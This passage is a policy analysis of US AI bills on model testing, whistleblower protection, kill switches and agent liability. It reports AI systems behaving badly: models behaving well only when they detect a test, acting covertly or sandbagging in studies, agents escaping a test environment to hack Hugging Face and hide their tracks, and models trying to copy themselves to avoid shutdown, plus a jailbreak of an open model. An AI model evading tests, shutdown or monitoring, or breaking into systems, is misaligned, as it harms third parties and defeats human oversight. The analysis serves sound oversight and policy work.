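Scheming poses a different difficulty, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) studied whether models can tell. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests.

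The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test roughly 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat. A program concerned with loss of control would have to test agents, so it would depend on the kind of test that models recognize more easily.

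A model can recognize a test without cheating on it. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from the testing organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a connection between the two in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They put models in more than 180 artificial situations where they could act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13 percent of the time before training meant to discourage this, and 0.4 percent of the time afterward.

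However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behavior less common. So some of the drop from 13 to 0.4 percent may have occurred because the models had become better at noticing the test. If an Energy Department team had measured 0.4 percent, it couldn't have been confident that the rate would stay that low after release. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones are probably at least as good at recognizing tests.

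Testers can also underestimate a model that isn't hiding its abilities. IFP, a Washington think tank that studies innovation policy, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software and tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that brings out its full ability. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to learn whether a faulty question caused it to fail.

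The bill's "blind model evaluations" probably wouldn't help with test awareness. In a blind evaluation, the assessors usually don't know whose product they are judging, but the model can still recognize the test. Access to the model's weights would be more useful. With the weights, testers can briefly retrain a model on a task it seems unable to do. If it improves much faster than so little training could explain, it probably had the ability already. Testers can also look for internal activity associated with recognizing a test, suppress it, and see whether the model's behavior changes. These methods are far from foolproof, but outsiders who can only send a model questions can't use them.

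### Custody of the weights and training data

The duty to hand over weights is therefore both the program's best tool against scheming and one of its main security problems. If the department collected the weights of every leading American model, foreign spies could look for all of them in one place. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes a similar danger in the national laboratories' existing partnerships with AI companies, saying that they make intellectual-property theft more damaging and send sensitive data through more organizations, some with weaker security than others.

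The Energy Department did have some experience running a private developer's models. In August 2025, a month before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that Los Alamos National Laboratory was running OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year (NNSA, 2025). But OpenAI chose to provide its models and could negotiate the terms, whereas S. 2938 would let the Secretary demand the weights with no agreement on where to keep them or when to delete them. Congress could reduce the risk considerably by requiring testers to use a classified network, or to work on the company's own machines where practical.

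Training data and details of a model's design raise a somewhat different concern, because a competitor could use them to build its own model. The bill calls for independent outside assessors where feasible but has no rule to stop them from later working for a rival. The Trade Secrets Act already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, which answers part of Coyle's worry about the department sharing what it collects. The Secretary could also request only what the program needs. Testers do have a legitimate use for training data, since they could check whether it includes the test questions.

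### The Energy Department's capacity

The department was a more natural choice than its name suggests. Through NNSA, it leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear risks, according to DOE's *AI*, an overview of its national-security work. Seven national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, and DOE says its teams also use laboratory testbeds for red teaming. DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems that the department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced in July 2026. The department has the specialists and classified facilities to test for weaponization and threats to critical infrastructure, two of the risks that S. 2938 names.

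CAISI has the stronger claim to testing for loss of control and scheming. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Its researchers have also written on NIST's website about agents that cheat on evaluations. But CAISI is small, with about $15 million this year, while its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

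The bill does not mention CAISI. The Energy Department could still pay CAISI for help, since the Economy Act lets agencies buy services from one another. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, possibly Energy. One reason is that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety testing.

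IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI gives some idea of what the program might cost. The total is up to $84 million a year, but that includes work S. 2938 doesn't ask for, such as representing the United States in international standards bodies. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and monitoring the field and running the tests another $13.7 million. Together that is $38.3 million, before computing, contracts and support staff. That would pay for about 110 technical employees at the $350,000 IFP allows for each.

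The Energy Department could probably find that much money more easily than NIST could, though it would have to take it from other work. Finding the people within the 90 days allowed would be harder, because AI companies compete for the same specialists. The department could perhaps start nuclear and infrastructure tests on time with its existing testbeds and staff. Assembling a red team able to investigate scheming would likely take much longer, perhaps too long to inform the first recommendations to Congress.

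### Disclosure, approval and the fine

Opponents described the bill as a federal licensing system. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, said developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval". It quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The Free State Foundation (2026), which favors free markets, raised concerns about an Energy Department testing program and licensing plan in a later, much larger draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

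Their objection is partly right, since compulsory disclosure backed by daily fines is regulation in practice, as Coyle argued. The program would also take up employees' time and might delay releases. But the government would have no express power to reject a model. Ball's term "veto point" would apply only if a Secretary used repeated requests to hold up a release, which the bill's loose drafting might allow.

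People who fear a catastrophe have more reason to complain about the bill's lack of a veto. Supporters can reply that the government has to learn how to test models before it can set a passing standard. MIRI accepts that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence, but values it for the expertise it would build and the precedent it would set. A formal report of a serious danger would also put pressure on a company, because its executives could no longer claim ignorance.

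The government can sometimes block a model by other means. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. A test with an agreed standard might have given officials a better basis for it. Some bills that followed S. 2938 would let the government block a model.

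Even the duty to participate depends on a fine that may be too small to deter the largest companies. The minimum is $1 million a day, so a full year would come to $365 million for a single violation, about 4 percent of what OpenAI was projected to spend on computation for research and development in 2025. A company that expected to earn billions from a new model might decide to pay. Biometric Update, however, judged that $1 million a day would hurt the largest companies and probably deter them from treating the fine as a cost of doing business. A court could impose more than the minimum, but the bill gives no guidance on when to do so. The same minimum would apply to a startup that had modified someone else's large model, and a month of fines could easily bankrupt it.

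## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change for employees of AI companies?

Often only an AI developer's staff would know which records the Energy Secretary should request under S. 2938. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would bar employers from punishing workers who report certain dangers to the government or their managers.

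### Dangers that break no law

No single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. The laws that apply to them mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Government employees have a broader right to report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private employees do not. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, with New York an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An engineer who fears that a model could break out of its test environment may not be able to name any law the company has violated.

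This gap became a public issue in 2024, when OpenAI wanted a departing researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Senator Grassley's office says he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements the same year. The legal think tank LawAI traces the bill to this controversy.

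In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her complaints and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. In many retaliation cases, the employer has a plausible innocent explanation, so how well a whistleblower law protects employees depends on its rules about who has to prove what.

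### Whom and what the bill covers

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined later, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, on the same day. It has the same operative wording as the Senate bill. Six more House members have since cosponsored it, five of them Democrats.

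The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and the House bill to the Committee on Education and Workforce, each on the day it was introduced. BillTrack50 lists no later action on either bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists a Grassley-Coons amendment, number 6115, as "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators had not yet considered it but could call it up later.

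The bill would protect employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It has no computing threshold and no minimum company size, and an employer is more or less anyone in business who pays the worker. So it would apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI. Workers could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system
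- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a worker who reported a reasonable belief, even if it turned out to be wrong. If Congress also passed S. 2938, hiding a model from the Energy Department would violate federal law, and the whistleblower bill would protect an employee who reported it.

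The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also cover reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list journalists or the general public among the recipients.

For that reason, the bill might not have helped Kokotajlo much. OpenAI threatened his equity because he wouldn't sign an agreement. The bill forbids retaliation for making a report or helping an investigation, but not for refusing to sign. He also wanted to warn the public. Even if he had signed, the bill would have let him speak to Congress or a regulator, but not to a newspaper.

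### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill uses the procedure in the aviation industry's whistleblower law (section 42121 of title 49 of the U.S. Code). The worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, even if other factors mattered more. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. If these rules had applied to the OpenAI executive, and her warnings qualified as protected reports, the company would have had to meet that standard to show that it would have fired her anyway.

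If the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker hasn't caused the delay in bad faith, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

A worker would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the aviation law allows only 90 days for that complaint. The bill's longer deadlines apply only to the lawsuit, which can be filed up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker learns the important facts, but never after ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, take this to mean whichever of the first two dates is later. The wording could also mean the earlier date, but then the ten-year limit would have no purpose, so their reading is probably right. However, they list only the long limits, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection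 Act* describes a minimum of three years for filing a claim. A worker who relied on either source could miss the 90-day deadline and lose the chance to sue.

A worker who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add any other suitable remedy. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force the worker into arbitration (a private hearing in place of a court) first.

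### One engineer's case

Suppose an engineer in California maintains training software for an AI company. She discovers a flaw in a test environment that could let a model being tested for hacking skills reach the internet. The flaw breaks no law. Her manager wants to leave it until after a product launch. Two weeks later she writes to the head of security that the delay is dangerous, and on March 20 the company fires her for poor performance.

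Without the federal act, she would have a weak case. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, and she hasn't reported any. The state's newer AI law, SB 53, gives special protection to people whose job is to manage serious safety risks, which probably excludes her. She could argue that her dismissal violated public policy, but she would have to persuade a court that some existing law expressed that policy.

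Under the act, she could file a complaint until June 18. She would argue that the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and she could cite the two weeks between her messages and her dismissal as evidence. The company would have to prove that it would have fired her for her performance anyway. Bad reviews from before her first warning might be enough, but reviews written afterward would look suspicious.

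If investigators found reasonable cause to believe an employee's complaint, the aviation whistleblower procedure would let the Labor Department order her temporary reinstatement while the company contested the case. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such orders. If the department hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she could go to court.

Her second message matters a lot because when she first told her manager about the flaw, the company hadn't yet had a chance to respond, so it could hardly have failed to respond appropriately. If it had fired her that afternoon, its lawyers could have argued that she had reported a danger but not an "AI violation". Congress surely doesn't want to protect only people who complain twice, but the bill's wording allows this argument.

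Suppose she earned $560,000 a year, half of it in equity, and won her job back after a year without other work. These figures are realistic, since self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues put the median for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If "back pay" means only salary, doubling it gives her $560,000, the same amount she would have earned had she kept her job. If it includes equity, she gets $1.12 million. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity, although a court could also compensate her for lost equity as damages.

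### California's narrower protections

SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. They share some features with the federal bill, but they protect far fewer people who report dangers that don't break any law.

| | Federal bill | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | Any employee or independent contractor | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks |
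| Which employers | Nearly all | Developers of frontier models |
| How serious the danger must be | "Substantial and specific" | Could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage |
| Outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress | California's attorney general, federal authorities |
| Contracts that silence staff | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Developers may not adopt or enforce them |

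The difference in how serious a danger must be would matter in a case like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models. An employee who spotted the flaw beforehand could reasonably have called it a substantial and specific danger. But to rely on SB 53, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage, a hard standard to meet for someone who had found only a flaw in a test environment.

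Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that California's SB 53 gives only "select employees" the right to report catastrophic risks, though they think the state could fix much of this by interpreting the law generously. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill because it would protect more people and more kinds of disclosure.

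But California's law is stronger on contracts. A developer there breaks the law by adopting an agreement that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, even if the developer never tries to enforce it. Under the federal bill, a company could still ask every new employee to sign such an agreement and count on most of them not knowing it was unenforceable. The federal bill doesn't override state law, so Californians who qualified could use both.

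### What advocates would add

Gitau and colleagues, who work with two nonprofits that support the bill, want to close this gap with a rule like the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17. That rule prohibits impeding someone from reporting to the commission, including with a confidentiality agreement, whether or not the agreement silences anyone. One case in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. A March 2026 Government Accountability Office report supports the change, finding that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them.

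The advocates object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the existing text. They say no other federal whistleblower law has it, and it would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They also think a whistleblower would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response. That overstates the problem a little, because a reasonable belief in both would be enough. But deleting the phrase would also protect our engineer's first warning, with no obvious downside for Congress.

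The bill also leaves outside testers partly unprotected. AI companies often let researchers from independent organizations examine a model before release, sometimes without paying them. The bill would stop a tester's employer from firing the tester for reporting an AI company to a regulator, but it wouldn't stop the AI company from cutting off the tester's access, because the company doesn't employ the tester. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

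Foreign employees face a more immediate risk. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common work visa for engineers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The bill's 180-day wait before a court case is three times as long. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This may be their most valuable proposal for the people it covers, but it is probably the hardest to get through a Republican Congress because it would change immigration law.

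Several of the other proposals would make retaliation more expensive. One would state explicitly that double back pay includes equity. Another would add a fine for each violation of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The advocates also want criminal penalties for managers who knowingly retaliate, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

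They would also protect employees who report violations of state AI laws, or who warn the public when official channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. The state-law change seems easy to justify while states are writing most of the rules for AI. Protecting public warnings is harder to justify, since an employee who misjudged a danger could reveal a security flaw to the people most able to exploit it.

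### Trade secrets and security

No major AI company appears to have objected publicly to the bill. Companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, as OnLabor acknowledges, and the bill partly accommodates this interest by limiting who can receive a report. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so an employee who broke into a colleague's files to collect evidence would presumably not be protected.

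That word could cause trouble for honest employees too. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that immunity. A company could then argue that handing over the technical details was itself unlawful, so the new act didn't apply. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

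The bill also has no rules for handling sensitive material. An employee could take a description of how to steal a company's model weights to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary greatly in how well they protect information. A designated secure channel for such reports would reduce the risk without narrowing anyone's rights.

Employers outside the AI industry might have the stronger objection to the bill, because its definitions are so broad. If a bank that used AI in its lending dismissed an employee who had reported a minor breach of lending rules, it could face a federal retaliation claim and bear most of the burden of proof. Still, LawAI calls protections of this kind "minimally burdensome", and compared with S. 2938 they clearly are. The bill would not require AI companies to undergo tests or hand over model weights, and a company that never punished anyone for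 a protected report would owe nothing.

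## What did the bills on kill switches and rogue AI agents propose?

In 2026, after AI agents broke into several outside computer systems, members of Congress proposed rules for who can stop an AI system that has escaped and who pays for the damage. Protecting employees who report risks might prevent an accident, but it doesn't resolve either question.

### The break-ins

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had caused a cyber incident while the company was testing their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. They had breached Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the breach a week before the announcement.

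The German broadcaster DW reported that the system left its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to try to complete its task. The models therefore seem to have pursued a goal OpenAI gave them by a means nobody at OpenAI had chosen, which matters for both kinds of bill.

*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that the attack involved about 1,000 agents. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) puts the number at about 1,200 and adds that the agents tried to steal data and cover their tracks.

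By the end of September, Hawley could list further attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, and companies and universities. Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census and SEC data but had only tried to hack the Education Department's website. According to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), nobody had brought criminal charges over the Hugging Face or Australian breaches by mid-October.

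### Who would need a kill switch

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who also introduced the House whistleblower bill, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23. The bill would make certain companies keep the technical ability to shut down their most expensive AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order them to use it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

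To be covered, a company would have to operate a covered AI system or a product that includes one, offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition would exempt some developers of powerful models, at least temporarily. A startup that released its first large model in March and earned $2 billion from it by December would have no duties until January. A company that built a powerful model only for its own research would never have any duties. OpenAI easily qualifies because of ChatGPT. The shutdown duty applies to "a covered technology" of a covered company, so it presumably extends to OpenAI's unreleased models too.

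S. 2938 measures a system by its training operations, while Lieu and Moran's bill covers any system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. If an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, then $100 million buys 50 million hours. A chip running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so $100 million buys roughly 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below the threshold in S. 2938. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fall far short, since its main training stage would cost only about $13 million at $2 an hour.

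Because the threshold is in dollars, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied if the hourly price of computing halved. The bill does not specify whether to use today's price or the price at the time of training. If it is today's, an old model could stop being covered just because chips got cheaper. However, the threshold covers what it took to develop a system, not only to train it, so it probably includes reinforcement learning and perhaps failed experiments. That would avoid some of the gaps in S. 2938.

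The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, without asking Congress. This gives the Secretary far more freedom than S. 2938 gives the Energy Secretary, which is probably right for a technology that changes this fast. But a company could not be sure from the text alone whether the law would apply to it next year.

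### What would trigger an order

The department could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hiding an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
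- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Lieu and Moran's definition is narrower than the one in S. 2938, which is broad enough that a chatbot could meet it by answering in the wrong language. Their definition concerns goals, and its example about disobeying instructions covers only critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings.

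Only the second kind of incident requires harm. If a deployed model hid even one harmless action from its monitoring software, that would technically be a covered incident. Because its response would have to be "proportionate", the department couldn't reasonably switch off a whole model for that. But a Secretary who wanted to pressure a particular company could easily find an incident to cite.

The bill is surprisingly weak in another way, because the department can issue an order only after an incident has happened. The sponsors' press release, Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". It lists Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities led the Commerce Department to use export law against them, as one of two problems the bill addresses. As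 written, the bill wouldn't address that problem, because the department has no ground for an order against a model with dangerous abilities that hasn't yet done any of the four things. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in the part about which technical abilities companies should maintain.

The two key definitions may not cover the Hugging Face hack, the other problem that the sponsors cite. Covered incidents and loss-of-control scenarios have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they broke out. The exclusion makes sense in general, because testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and a company would test less if every success obliged it to file a report and risk a shutdown.

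The government's best answer would be that breaking into another company isn't part of any test. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. They could add that the models were pursuing their assigned task, so there was no unintended goal. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described the trigger as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, which would fit the hack much better than the bill's language about goals.

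If the agents hid what they did, the government could instead use the third kind of incident, concealment, though it would still have to show that the testing exclusion didn't apply. The version of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, which may explain why the text fits the most famous incident so poorly. Congress could fix the text by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

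### Carrying out and challenging an order

The bill would require companies to be able to cut off individual accounts, end all access, or stop a model from producing answers. When writing its rules, the department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers who depend on it to an earlier version.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The department would also have to report the incident and the order to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

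If the department ordered a company to shut down its main model at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the company asked on Wednesday, the Secretary would have until the following Monday to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill wouldn't prevent the judges from suspending the order while they consider it.

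That is reasonably quick for a company that disputes the facts, but the order has no expiry date, and the bill has no test for when the department must lift it. The department only has to match its order to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. It must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that requirement for emergency orders. If hospitals and power companies relied on the model, a shutdown might do more damage than the incident, and the Secretary should have to weigh that.

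A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million for breaking the bill's other rules. Unlike S. 2938, the bill sets maximum rather than minimum fines, requires a hearing first, and excuses minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days. Even the higher fine might not deter the largest companies. A model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than shutting the model down. However, the attorney general would probably ask a court to enforce the order, and defying a court is much more serious.

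Companies would also have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days of learning about them, which S. 2938 does not require. That deadline is long for software incidents, though. In July, the department would have learned of the breach from Hugging Face well before the 15 days ended.

### Copies and open models

Whether a shutdown works depends mostly on where the model is running. When an AI agent breaks into a distant computer, the model usually stays on its developer's servers and sends instructions over the internet. If the developer stops the model there, every agent that depends on it stops too. This would probably have worked against the Hugging Face attack, as long as OpenAI's models were running on computers that OpenAI controlled. Any ordinary software that the agents had left behind could keep running.

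A developer's off switch would not work on a copy of its model running on servers the developer doesn't control. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, who supports the bill, said in the sponsors' release that models in controlled tests had tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. The bill tries to catch this early by treating a model's unauthorized access to its own weights as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. But the company has 15 days to report the incident, and a copy could spread widely in that time. The government would then have to find the computers running it, some of them perhaps abroad, and persuade or force their owners to act.

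The same problem exists from the start with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that only publishes weights probably isn't covered, since it doesn't offer the model through a hosted service. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting somebody else's open model might be covered. The department could order that company to stop, but the order wouldn't affect people running the model on their own machines. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definitions, but a new definition wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

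葉 also reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts their argument.

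Lieu argues for acting anyway because closed models are the ones causing trouble now. In an August 6 CNBC interview published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorization. That is a good reason to pass a law that works only on closed models, as long as nobody expects it to work on others. In late November, Lieu still hoped to pass the bill during the lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

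### Senator Kennedy's emergency button

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require companies to build an emergency off button into superintelligent models, Anadolu Agency's Turkish service reported. Lieu and Moran's proposal is more immediate because its dollar threshold already covers models on the market. A requirement that applies only to superintelligent models could have no effect for years, or could lead to disputes over which models qualify.

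Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which blocked the request. The next day he called it "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure first. He had a point about procedure, because Kennedy had planned to introduce the measure the same day as the request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*), which left no time for a committee to examine it.

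### Why hacking law doesn't fit

A kill switch limits the damage from an attack but doesn't compensate anyone for it. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids breaking into a company's computers to take data. But it may not cover a case like Hugging Face, because its main offenses require somebody to have accessed a computer intentionally. A separate offense covers causing damage recklessly, but it also requires the break-in to be intentional.

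If a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a bank, the agent is just a tool and the criminal's intent is clear. But a prosecutor has nobody to accuse when an agent decides to break in by itself. The engineers who started the test didn't intend to access Hugging Face's systems. Courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job by attributing the employee's state of mind to the company. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and no court has a settled way to decide what it intended or whether that should count against its developer.

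Even a very careless company could escape liability. Suppose a developer watched its agents break out of a test environment twice, then ran the same test again with the same safeguards. A jury might well find that the developer was reckless about another break-in, but the law requires intent. Victims can also sue for their losses under the law, but they have to show that the defendant violated it, so they must prove intent too.

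### Liability for operators and developers

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed to change this with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the 1986 law to make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley announced the bill on September 29, 2026, and the senators had introduced it by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

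As 葉 describes it, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said executives might go to prison if their products caused damage.

The knowledge requirement would hardly matter for a leading AI company. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities when they escaped, so it could not claim to be surprised by them. The words "should have known" are sensible, because requiring actual knowledge would reward companies for not testing. The case against such a company would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Jurors would have little to compare them with, since no federal standard exists for containing an AI agent during a test. S. 2938 would help by requiring the Energy Department to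 recommend containment protocols. A prosecutor could then ask why a company had ignored them.

Civil courts often apply this kind of standard, and it seems a fair way to decide who pays for a break-in, but it is harder to justify prison on the same basis. American criminal law occasionally punishes people for failing to notice dangers they should have noticed, but serious crimes usually require more. Congress could keep the developer standard for lawsuits and require recklessness for criminal charges.

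The rule for operators, meaning the people or companies that put an agent to work, is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) says that Hawley wanted to make users liable for reckless deployment. 葉 describes a test that is harder to meet, under which the operator must have known that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. If a small business told an agent to complete its customer records and later found that the agent had broken into a supplier's database, the business would almost certainly not be liable under 葉's version. Under the recklessness test, it might have to explain why it had given the agent so much freedom.

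Open-weight models would also pose a problem here, because a developer could release one with good safeguards knowing that users can remove them in an afternoon. If those safeguards did not count as "reasonable," perhaps no company would publish a capable open model in the United States.

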